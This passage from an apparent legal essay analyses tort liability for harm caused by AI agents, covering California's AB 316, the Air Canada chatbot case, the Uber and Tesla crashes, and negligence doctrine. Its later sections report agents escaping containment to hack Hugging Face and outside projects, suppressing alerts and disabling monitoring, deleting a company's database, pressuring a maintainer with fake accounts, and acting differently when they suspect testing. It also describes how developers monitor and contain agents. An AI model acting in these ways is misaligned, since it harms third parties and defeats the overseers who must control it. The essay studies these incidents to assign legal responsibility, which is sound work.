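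The last subsection was added in response to objections from the bill's opponents. TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, warned that the bill would risk imposing strict liability and would remove arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce later made a narrower objection. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) reports that they understood why nobody should escape liability by blaming an autonomous AI, but feared that a court might exclude *any* evidence about how the AI had behaved. The Senate added the subsection on 2 September 2025. The bill then passed the Senate by 38 votes to 0, as LegiScan's *CA AB316* records, and the Assembly agreed to the changes by 78 to 0.

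Another trade group, Chamber of Progress, objected that the bill barred a defence before anyone had settled when plaintiffs could sue. The sponsors thought waiting was the problem. The Children's Advocacy Institute, at the University of San Diego, complained that courts had taken 25 years to decide that Amazon's marketplace was subject to the same product rules as a corner shop. Its letter to the governor, *Request for Signature* (2025), compares the barred defence to that of a negligent dog owner who blames the dog.

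### Whether AB 316 changes any outcome

In her office's statement *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), Assemblywoman Maggy Krell called the measure a "simple but powerful guardrail". Legislative staff made more modest claims for it. In the privacy committee's analysis, they wrote that nobody appears to have used the defence in California and that it would probably fail if tried. The final Assembly analysis, the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), calls the bill "largely preemptive".

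That analysis gives the example of a company that skips recommended safety tests on the navigation software it sells for driverless cars. A car meets an unmarked road closure, accelerates instead of stopping, and badly injures a pedestrian. Under AB 316, the pedestrian wins if she proves that the company tested carelessly and that this caused her injury, regardless of any choice attributed to the software. She would very likely have won without AB 316 too, because the tests were meant to find errors at road closures, so the software's error could hardly count as an independent cause.

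If the company had tested thoroughly and the car had failed in a way no reasonable firm could have expected, the pedestrian would probably lose her negligence claim under either version of the law. Although the company can no longer argue that the AI caused the injury autonomously, it can still argue that it was careful and that the injury was unforeseeable. The law firm Baker Botts also reads the section as a narrow bar, under which the plaintiff must still prove her case.

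AB 316's bar matters most when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it. Suppose a property manager gives an AI agent access to tenants' bank details so that it can collect rent, and the agent meets its target by emptying one tenant's savings account. AB 316 prevents the manager from comparing this to a theft by a stranger, which often breaks the link between a defendant and the harm. Even without the bar, a court might well have held that the manager should have limited the agent's access to prevent this, and the tenant would have won.

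In practice, the law may affect juries and settlements. A company can no longer delay a case by litigating the defence, or invite jurors to blame the machine. Many jurors would blame it with little prompting. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, gave 199 Americans two stories each from a set of four about accidental harm involving AI, including a faked kidnapping and a loss of data. Participants divided the fault between victim, deployer, user and AI system, and 36% put some of it on the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked participants to divide the fault again. Some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user instead of the deployer in 27% to 73% of the cases in which a participant had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted.

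AB 316 does not stop this, because defendants may still argue that the victim or the user was at fault. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that careless deployers and users of generative AI should be jointly and severally liable, which would let the victim collect the whole award from any one of them. That would help when a court shifts blame to a user with no money, but not when it shifts blame to the victims themselves, because it still deducts their own share.

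### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The legislators' only real example of the defence came from Canada. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral, that he could pay full fare and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the refund because its policy required passengers to apply before they flew. In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02 in damages, interest and fees.

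Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline "in effect" suggested that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. Californian officials and the press reported that Air Canada itself had called the chatbot a separate legal entity, but in the passage that the privacy committee quotes, this is Rivers's interpretation of the airline's argument.

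The ruling is a weak precedent because the tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts. The airline's chatbot was also doing the job it had been given, informing customers, though it did so badly, whereas the July agents went somewhere OpenAI had not sent them. The case does show that an adjudicator may have little patience with the argument when a company offers nothing else to support it.

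Air Canada's second argument, which companies use far more often, was that Moffatt should have followed the link in the chatbot's message to the correct policy. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator is the person nearest to the accident but may have had little control over it.

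One of Elish's cases was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. The operators cut back the emergency cooling because they thought there was too much water, and early accounts blamed them. But a light on the control panel had misled them. It went out when the system sent the signal to close the valve, whether or not the valve had closed.

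The same thing could happen after an AI agent escapes. The person at OpenAI who advised on 27 June that the run didn't need to be stopped could easily be treated as the cause of the break-in, even though other people had chosen which runs to monitor and how securely to contain the agents. Human supervision may also fail for reasons the supervisor can't see. Boone reports that, according to California's complaint, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

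A supervisor's lapse seldom breaks the legal link to the deployer, because someone who fails to notice a danger hasn't made a free and informed choice to cause harm. If the supervisor works for the deployer, the deployer is normally liable for the lapse as their employer. The danger that the supervisor will take the blame for a failure of the wider system is greater in criminal cases, where the supervisor may face prison while the company may go unpunished.

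### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat to take over if something went wrong. Investigators concluded that she had been streaming a television programme on her phone. Her lawyers later said she was only listening to it and had been looking at work messages.

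The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, reported in November 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, long enough for the car to stop. But Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside a crossing, so it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving and, to avoid false alarms, had programmed a one-second delay before hard braking. Some months before the crash, it had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

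The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risk poorly, supervising its safety drivers too weakly, and failing to address the inattention that sets in when a machine usually works. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's lax oversight of testing as contributing factors.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) suggests that even such a detailed investigation may not settle whether the cause was human oversight, the programming of the sensors or a wider flaw in the system. A court would not need to choose one, because Herzberg would probably have lived if either Vasquez had been watching or the software had recognised a pedestrian, so both failures were factual causes. A second person in the car could have guarded against Vasquez's lapse, so the lapse is unlikely to break the link to Uber. Uber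 settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks, and no civil court divided the fault.

The criminal case, however, was only against Vasquez. In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB finished its report, the prosecutor Sheila Polk announced that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

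This is close to a textbook moral crumple zone. Vasquez was at fault, because her only job was to watch the road and she didn't do it. The objection is that Uber's managers had designed the job so that one bored person was the last protection against known weaknesses in the software, and no prosecutor asked a court to judge that decision.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A Florida jury divided the fault between a driver and a manufacturer. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to stay attentive. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a stop sign at the end of the road at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the parked vehicle, and badly injured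 her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and he admitted that watching the road was his responsibility. The claimants replied that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, had done too little to keep them attentive, and had encouraged them to trust it too much. McGee testified that he had expected the car to brake for an obstacle.

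In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee had already settled. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said it would appeal.

The jury found the driver, McGee, mostly to blame, but did not treat his fault as breaking the link to Tesla. The claimants said his inattention was the very danger Tesla should have designed for. A company that sells an AI agent with a warning that users must check its work is in a similar position if it knows that many of them won't. The comparison is limited because the claim depended on proving a defect in the product and its warnings, and because McGee was pressing the accelerator, which makes the evidence about Autopilot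 itself harder to interpret.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024

Juries reach such verdicts years after a crash, and another jury might have divided the fault differently. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allocates responsibility in advance. Each car that regulators approve as self-driving must have an authorised company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, that is responsible for how it drives. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge", who is generally immune from prosecution for offences such as speeding or dangerous driving but must still insure the car and take over when it gives a proper warning.

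Regulators can fine the company, order it to fix the fault, or suspend its authorisation, but the company does not take on the driver's offences. Hiding safety information from regulators is a crime, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured. The Act also restricts advertising that might lead drivers to think an ordinary car can drive itself. The government plans to bring the main scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

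The Act would not have protected Vasquez or McGee. Vasquez was the safety driver in Uber's prototype and McGee was driving an ordinary Tesla with driver assistance, so both would still have counted as drivers under the British scheme. The Act's immunity begins only when a regulator has decided that the car can be trusted to drive without someone watching it. Until then, the human driver can still take the blame for the machine's failure. Even after that, a user-in-charge who sleeps through a warning to take over can still be blamed.

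The idea would only partly transfer to AI agents. A regulator can test whether a car drives as safely as a careful and competent human driver. It is much less clear what the regulator would test for a general-purpose agent that both books travel and edits databases.

### Dividing liability by how the person and the AI interacted

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes that courts instead look at how the person and the AI agent were working together when things went wrong. The framework borrows from Bratman's account of shared plans, but Yao does not claim that an AI agent really shares a plan with anyone. The agent's log would be the main evidence.

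One of Yao's cases concerns Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Another is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. A third draws on lawsuits against Character.AI over chatbot companions that allegedly began, gradually, to encourage vulnerable users to harm themselves.

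| How they interacted | Example | Existing rule that Yao would adapt | Who would mainly be liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person controls every step | A calculator or a search query | Product defects and warnings | The user, or the maker of a defective tool |
| The person sets the goal and the agent chooses the means | The Davos sponsorship | Independent contractors | The developer or deployer, unless the user approved the means |
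| The AI advises and the person acts | The invented court decisions | Professional negligence and misrepresentation | The professional, or the developer if the system hid its uncertainty |
| The agent substitutes a goal of its own | The chatbot companion | An employee who abandons the job for private purposes | The developer, under product liability |

A court would classify the harmful step, not the whole incident, by asking whether a person had set a goal, whether the log connected that goal to the step, whether the agent had permission for the step, and whether it did something high-risk without asking first. In the July case, OpenAI set the goal of solving ExploitGym and the agents broke into Hugging Face to reach it, so the break-in was an unauthorised means to an authorised goal. Since OpenAI was both developer and deployer, the framework would leave no responsibility to divide between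 the two roles.

The argument that the machine's choice breaks the link to the deployer is stronger for PocketOS. The company set the task, but the agent chose to delete a storage volume to get past an obstacle. Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard, under which developers must make agents seek confirmation before any irreversible step. This standard would shift much of the responsibility to the firms that built the coding agent, though PocketOS might keep some for leaving the access token where the agent could find it.

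The borrowed rules fit AI agents less neatly than the table suggests. Someone who hires an independent contractor usually avoids liability for the contractor's methods because the contractor can be sued. An employee who drives off on a private errand is liable for the accident he causes, even when his employer is not. An AI agent can't be held liable in either role, so Yao holds the developer or deployer liable instead. That may be sensible, since they can build in the confirmations, but it is a choice about who should pay and does not follow from the old rules.

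The proposal could also conflict with AB 316. A user who tells a Californian court that the agent had abandoned its task comes close to raising the barred defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The user would instead have to present the same log as evidence of the developer's fault, which the statute allows. If the records are missing, Yao would let courts draw conclusions against whichever company controlled the logging, so a developer could not avoid liability by keeping no records.

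## What a careful deployer should have foreseen and prevented

Negligence is the usual civil claim over unintended harm. It requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation, and damage of a kind that the law compensates, none of which depends on what the defendant wanted.

A defendant's honest belief is no defence either. In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), a man built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages. People repeatedly warned him that it might catch fire, and he said he would chance it. The haystack caught fire and burned the cottages down. His lawyers argued that he had used his best judgement and should not suffer for lacking the highest intelligence, but the court held him to the caution of an ordinarily prudent person. A court can hold a company that runs an AI agent to the same standard.

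The requirements of duty and damage defeat many claims. Someone whose activity creates a risk of physical harm normally owes a duty of care to the people it endangers, but courts are reluctant to extend this duty to purely financial losses. In a 1973 English case, a contractor cut the power cable to a steelworks. The owner recovered the value of the metal spoiled in the furnace and the profit on it, but not the profit on the work it could have done while the power was off. California's Supreme Court likewise rejected claims in 2019 by businesses that had lost customers because a gas leak drove residents away. If a car rental firm loses a day's trade because an AI agent wiped its supplier's database, its loss is also purely financial, so it may do better to sue the supplier for breach of contract.

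### Ayres and Balkin on risky agents

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes applying objective standards of this kind to areas of law that now depend on intent. Ayres and Balkin worry that a company could avoid a rule that requires intent by giving the work to an AI program that has none. They compare the program to a human agent who works for a principal, and argue that nobody should owe less care because they used software instead of a person. For example, a firm that manages clients' money under the strictest duty of care would owe the same duty if a program chose the investments.

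They propose two ways to close the loophole. A court could presume that a program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or it could set intent aside and ask whether the people who designed, trained and ran the program took reasonable care.

Ayres and Balkin's main example is libel. An American public figure who sues over a false story must prove that the writer knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, because an easier test might frighten people out of saying things worth hearing. Ayres and Balkin argue that this reason doesn't apply to a program, which has no liberty to protect and can't be silenced by fear. If a chatbot invents a criminal record for a senator, they would treat the chatbot like a badly designed product and ask whether its developer had used reasonable care in testing it and filtering its output.

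The argument holds even if AI agents have intentions, because a court could still judge how carefully their deployer had contained them. It is weaker on the fear of liability, because although a program cannot fear liability, its developer can, and might make the chatbot refuse to discuss politicians at all. Ayres and Balkin think a negligence standard is flexible enough to avoid discouraging useful innovation, which is plausible when the penalty is damages but less so when it is prison. They list criminal law among the areas that depend on intent, but both of their worked examples, libel and copyright, are civil.

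The two methods can also lead to different results. Suppose a hospital takes every sensible precaution and its AI agent still copies patient files from a clinic's server. The hospital is liable if a court presumes that the agent intended this and attributes the intention to the hospital, but not if the court asks how careful the hospital was. The second method is fairer because the court judges the hospital on something it could control.

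### The Hand formula

How much care is reasonable depends partly on what the care would cost. Judge Learned Hand expressed this in algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and sank with her cargo of flour. The employee who should have been looking after her had been away for 21 hours. Hand reasoned that a precaution is due when its burden (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L):

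B < P × L

He concluded that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, which reduced what it could recover.

Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so it is more accurate to compare a precaution's cost with the expected loss it would avoid. In an invented example, a software firm has an AI agent that deletes stored data 500 times a year. Each year there is a 2% chance that it will wipe the live database, which would cost $400,000, so the expected loss is $8,000 a year.

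The firm could require an engineer to confirm each deletion. Each confirmation costs $1.50 in the engineer's time, and the software costs $1,250 a year, so with 500 deletions a year the burden is $2,000. The engineer would catch nine out of ten mistakes, cutting the chance of a wipe from 2% to 0.2%. The table compares this step with alternatives.

| Precaution | Yearly burden | Expected loss avoided each year | Due? |
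|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm each deletion | $2,000 | 1.8% × $400,000 = $7,200 | Yes |
| Confirm all 50,000 steps that the agent takes | $76,250 | $8,000 at most | No |
| Keep deleted data for 48 hours, which cuts the loss to $40,000 | $500 | 2% × $360,000 = $7,200 | Yes |
| Confirm each deletion when the 48-hour delay is already in place | $2,000 | 1.8% × $40,000 = $720 | No |

The confirmation step is worthwhile if it is the only protection, but not if the firm can already undo deletions cheaply. A court therefore has to consider which other protections were in place.

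Negligence law also makes a firm count its customers' losses as well as its own. If $100,000 of the loss would fall on the firm and $300,000 on its customers, a firm that considered only itself would skip the step, because spending $2,000 would save it only $1,800 a year.

### The PocketOS deletion

No one has published figures that would allow the same calculation for PocketOS, the car rental software company whose database a coding agent deleted. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that the company lost three months of reservations and that its founder, Jeremy Crane, described 30 hours of disruption. Railway, the company's cloud provider, then restored the data from its disaster backups. Railway's chief executive said this took 30 minutes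 once he and Crane were in touch.

The missing precaution was evidently easy to add. A customer who deleted a storage volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the programming interface, which the agent used, took effect at once. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway gave the interface the same 48-hour delay within days. Railway had also received at least one warning. In about March, the customer johanstivenrengifo reported in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* that an AI agent asked to look into a connection error had instead deleted the disk that held the data.

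In an American federal court, a claimant cannot use a repair made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent, because allowing this might discourage repairs. The claimant can use the repair to show that the precaution was feasible, but only if the defendant disputes that.

PocketOS could not change Railway's interface, but it controlled what its agent could access. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the company did not know the access token could delete live data. A court would ask whether a reasonable firm would have checked. In the company's favour, TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* describes tokens with broad permissions that extended across environments. But the backups were on the same volume as the live data, and keeping a copy elsewhere is a long-established precaution.

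Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a fully privileged token. Crane placed more of the blame on Railway's design, and also pointed out that Cursor itself stresses human approval for privileged operations. A jury could find all three companies careless and divide the fault among them.

### When nobody knows the probability

The invented example assumed a 2% chance of a wipe, which a real firm would have had to guess. If the true figure were 0.1%, the confirmation step would avoid only $360 of expected loss a year and would not be worth $2,000; if it were 10%, the step would avoid $36,000. Hand wrote in 1949 that the cost of care is the only factor that can ever be put into numbers, and that often even this is impossible.

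An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of similar journeys, but a company about to test a new AI model has no such record. The lack of a record matters most when the possible loss is enormous. If escaped agents could do $10 billion of damage, the expected loss is $10,000 when the chance is one in a million and $10 million when it is one in a thousand. A developer and its critics could both guess honestly and reach opposite conclusions about whether an expensive safeguard is worth its cost.

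A court can sometimes avoid guessing how likely the harm was by working out how likely it would have to be to justify the precaution. The confirmation step is worth its cost if the chance of a wipe is more than about 0.56% a year, or one wipe in 180 years. A judge who cannot estimate the true chance may still be confident that it is higher than that.

English courts reason similarly, but without the arithmetic. In *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1966), a ship's engineer let furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour, where it caught fire and damaged two other ships. The Privy Council held that although the risk of fire was small, a reasonable engineer would not have ignored it, because stopping the spill was easy and cost nothing. This precedent is awkward for OpenAI, which already had monitors on many of its training runs in July and could presumably have added them to its cybersecurity tests without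 great expense.

Jurors who know that an accident happened also tend to overestimate how likely it was. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this in 1995 with a story about a city that could pay someone to operate a drawbridge in winter to prevent a flood. Of the people who had to decide in advance, 24% would have paid, but 57% of those who learned that the flood had happened thought the city was negligent for not paying.

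### Whether the exact conduct must be foreseeable

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that for a deployer to be responsible, only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not how it comes about. On this view, an agent's unpredictability is part of the risk that the deployer should foresee, so it is no excuse to say, as deployers often do, that nobody could have predicted what the agent did.

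In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left a manhole open under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy took a lamp inside and knocked it into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. Although nobody would have expected an explosion, the House of Lords allowed his claim because it was foreseeable that a child might burn himself on a lamp.

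But a year later, the Court of Appeal rejected a claim on similar facts. A factory worker had knocked a cover into a bath of extremely hot liquid. The cover did no harm at first, but then it reacted chemically and the liquid erupted over a man standing nearby. The court held that a splash was foreseeable but an eruption was not, although either would have burned him.

The judges in these cases disagreed about how broadly to describe the harm, and the outcome of a claim about an AI agent may depend on the same choice. Nobody at OpenAI could have predicted that agents would enter Hugging Face by uploading a malicious dataset, but from late May the company could have predicted that agents with a hacking task and a way onto the internet might hack an outsider. An even broader description, such as "the agent might do something unauthorised", would make almost everything foreseeable and bring negligence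 close to strict liability.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement*, an influential summary of case law, limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless. In one of its examples, a hunter hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it on her foot and breaks a toe. He is not liable for the injury, because the reason not to give guns to children is that they might shoot someone.

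Under this test, leaving a token that permits deletion where an agent can use it is careless because the agent might delete something, so the deployer is responsible for a deletion however it comes about. If the agent had instead sent a false report to the police, the token would have been irrelevant, and the claimant would have to show that the deployer was careless in some other way. California's AB 316 bars the defence that an AI acted autonomously, but both sides can still argue about whether the harm falls within the risk that made the deployer careless.

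### First incidents and later ones

A company involved in the first incident of its kind can argue that it had no warning. The argument succeeded in *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954). In 1947, two patients at an English hospital became paralysed after spinal injections. The hospital had stored the glass ampoules of anaesthetic in disinfectant, which seeped in through cracks too fine to see. Nobody in the profession knew of this danger until a textbook described it in 1951, so the Court of Appeal held that the hospital had not been negligent. But Lord Denning said that a hospital that continued to store ampoules this way after the textbook's warning would be negligent.

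OpenAI's position is weaker than the hospital's because its own staff had seen agents reach the internet before the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI also acknowledged in July that a model used internally had previously taken actions nobody wanted. When OpenAI replayed some of these cases with new safeguards, the model still tried, without good reason, to connect to other employees' computing resources. OpenAI judged that the behaviour its safeguards missed was minor, and it is a weaker warning than the escapes in May and June.

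*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) discloses that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into an outside organisation's systems in January 2026. Anthropic discovered this only in August, in transcripts that its original search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The January incident could not have warned anyone before July, because no one knew about it, but a claimant could argue that Anthropic should have found it sooner.

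After July, the argument that nobody had any warning is much less convincing for the whole industry, because courts expect companies to keep up with what others in their trade have learned. In August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. Blycha and colleagues go further and argue that directors ought to know about the risk even from agents that staff use without permission, because directors have a duty to find out what is happening in the business.

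A developer would not escape liability just by showing that other developers ran the same risk. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to pick up the weather warnings. Although few tug owners supplied radios at the time, Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt a precaution. OpenAI wrote in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the Hugging Face case shows why the industry needs stronger standards. A claimant could quote that against any developer that cites common practice as a defense.

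But earlier incidents make a later one foreseeable only if it involves the same kind of harm. If an AI agent bribed an official for the first time, its deployer could fairly say that a series of break-ins had not made bribery foreseeable.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, discovered an incident of its own. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. AISI had run a hacking challenge 122 times with several models, deliberately giving them open internet access and switching off some safety filters. In 10 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of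 the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among the 43 that used its Claude Mythos 5 model.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an outside software project, created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, and tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants. The maintainer rejected the code, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026). AISI found no real-world harm, and there can be no claim in negligence without harm, however careless the test was.

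To find out what would have stopped the model, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*) replayed the run in a simulation. Agents on long tasks work from a summary of what they have done so far, and the researchers added facts to that summary. After they added 16 facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample, even though it often said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

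The researchers then tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four did so in 1% or fewer.

The low rates are less reassuring than they seem. The newer Claude models often suspected that their behaviour was being tested, and might act differently elsewhere. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but its written reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles rather than harm. GPT-6 Astra's rate is hard to interpret because in 89% of samples it stated that the results from its tools were fabricated.

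This result matters for a negligence claim because it shows that a written instruction is a weak precaution. The researchers tested only hacking tasks, and they put their instruction in the summary. A deployer would usually put it in the original instructions, where it might work better. Even so, a deployer that gives an agent broad access and relies on telling it what not to do will now struggle to call a violation unforeseeable. Brinsa notes that the agent in the PocketOS case broke its written rules but never exceeded its access. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) likewise concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

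### OpenAI's safeguards of November 2026

OpenAI now takes a similar approach. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published on 18 November, describes several layers of protection, so if one fails, another may still prevent the harm. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, gives a detailed account. OpenAI accepts that it cannot yet rely on alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) alone to prevent harm. It therefore trains its most advanced models without an internet connection and monitors all of their reasoning. If a monitor detects that a model has got online, the job stops automatically. Models also have to pass a safety review before staff use them in ordinary work, and another before public release.

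*Control Room* describes a central system that OpenAI can also use to stop a job. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds once someone decides to intervene. On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job.

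A claimant in federal court could not use these improvements to prove that OpenAI was negligent in July, for the same reason that Railway's repair could not prove negligence in April. But many American courts admit a company's own report on what went wrong, so OpenAI's statement that early signals "should have" triggered a response could be evidence.

The improvements matter more for future cases because they show what a developer can do. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI even says that structured safety documents should be required before any advanced training run of this kind continues. A developer that trained a similar model without them would have to explain why. A car rental software firm could afford to check what its access tokens allow, but it would not need its own Control Room, since the cost would be out of proportion to the risk.

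### If reasonable care cannot remove the risk

In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne argues that if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that AI agents pose to third parties, companies must consider whether negligence is the right framework. OpenAI's experience supports this concern. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that after OpenAI strengthened its containment, it directed its strongest models to attack the new defenses, and they found new routes to the internet. If an agent escapes from containment that no reasonable developer could have improved, the people it harms have no claim in negligence.

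One reply is that negligence law does not require anyone to remove all risk. A patient who suffers a known complication of careful surgery has no claim either. But the patient agreed to the operation, hoping to benefit from it, and Hugging Face gave no such consent.

If the remaining risk is too great, reasonable care means not running the test. Ayres and Balkin include the choice to use AI at all among the decisions the law should regulate. But courts usually look for a missing precaution and seldom hold that a lawful activity was careless in itself. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980 that negligence law therefore gives careful companies little reason to do less of something dangerous.

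Hawthorne's objection is a good reason to consider strict liability for harm that care cannot prevent. It has less force against the 2026 claims, because precautions were available and probably cheap in both the OpenAI and PocketOS cases.

### Whether liability discourages looking for risks

Anthropic found the January incident because it went looking, and it then told the organisation affected. Doing so may have invited a lawsuit that nobody would otherwise have brought, and other companies could conclude that not searching is safer.

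In theory, a company gains nothing by not monitoring its agents, because negligence covers what it should have known as well as what it did know. A company that never reads its agents' logs may be liable for not reading them. In practice, victims often cannot tell whose agent was responsible. Hugging Face, for example, did not know until OpenAI made the connection. A company that doesn't monitor its agents may therefore never face a claim, so negligence law only partly removes the incentive not to look.

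Lawmakers could give companies a reason to look for incidents. Since the 1970s, American aviation regulators have waived penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations, though not for accidents or crimes. A similar rule could reduce fines for developers that find and report incidents, while leaving victims free to sue. Without such a rule, a duty to report incidents would most affect the companies that already look for them.

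### When a known risk makes negligence reckless

Negligence becomes recklessness when someone recognises the risk and takes it anyway without a good enough reason. Under the Model Penal Code, a person is reckless if they "consciously" disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. In English criminal law, recklessness also depends on what the defendant foresaw. In *R v G* (2003), two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to newspapers behind a shop and left, expecting the flames to go out. The fire did about £1 million of damage. The House of Lords quashed their convictions because the boys had not seen the danger, even though any adult would have.

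Suppose a manager reads about PocketOS, asks an engineer whether the company's own coding agent could find a token that deletes live data, and learns that it could. If the manager leaves the token there because moving it would take an afternoon, that is reckless. A manager who read the same story and never thought to ask would probably be negligent. Having read about other companies' accidents makes it harder for a manager to credibly deny knowing about a risk in their own systems, though it does not by itself prove that they knew. Jurors can also infer awareness from emails and alerts.

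An American jury that finds a defendant reckless may award punitive damages on top of compensation. In many states, a contract that caps a supplier's liability does not limit what the supplier owes for harm caused by its own recklessness.

In the July case, OpenAI's repairs before the restart count against both recklessness and wilful blindness. But the people who approved the restart may have doubted that the repairs would hold, or known that the tests would run without monitors. Their messages from 5–7 July would be the most important evidence.

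## Safety offences that need no intent

From the eleventh century until 1846, English law could hold a thing responsible for a death. If a coroner's jury decided that an animal or object had killed someone, its owner forfeited it to the Crown as a deodand, from the Latin for "to be given to God". In practice, the jurors valued it and the owner paid that amount, or the township had to if the owner couldn't.

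Jurors had to decide which object had caused the death. William Blackstone, an eighteenth-century judge and legal writer, explained that if a man climbed the wheel of a stationary cart and fell to his death, the owner forfeited only the wheel. If the cart was moving and ran him over, the owner forfeited the cart and its load as well, because their weight had made the wheel more dangerous. The owner was liable because the cart had caused the death, so neither blaming the cart nor showing that he had been careful was an excuse.

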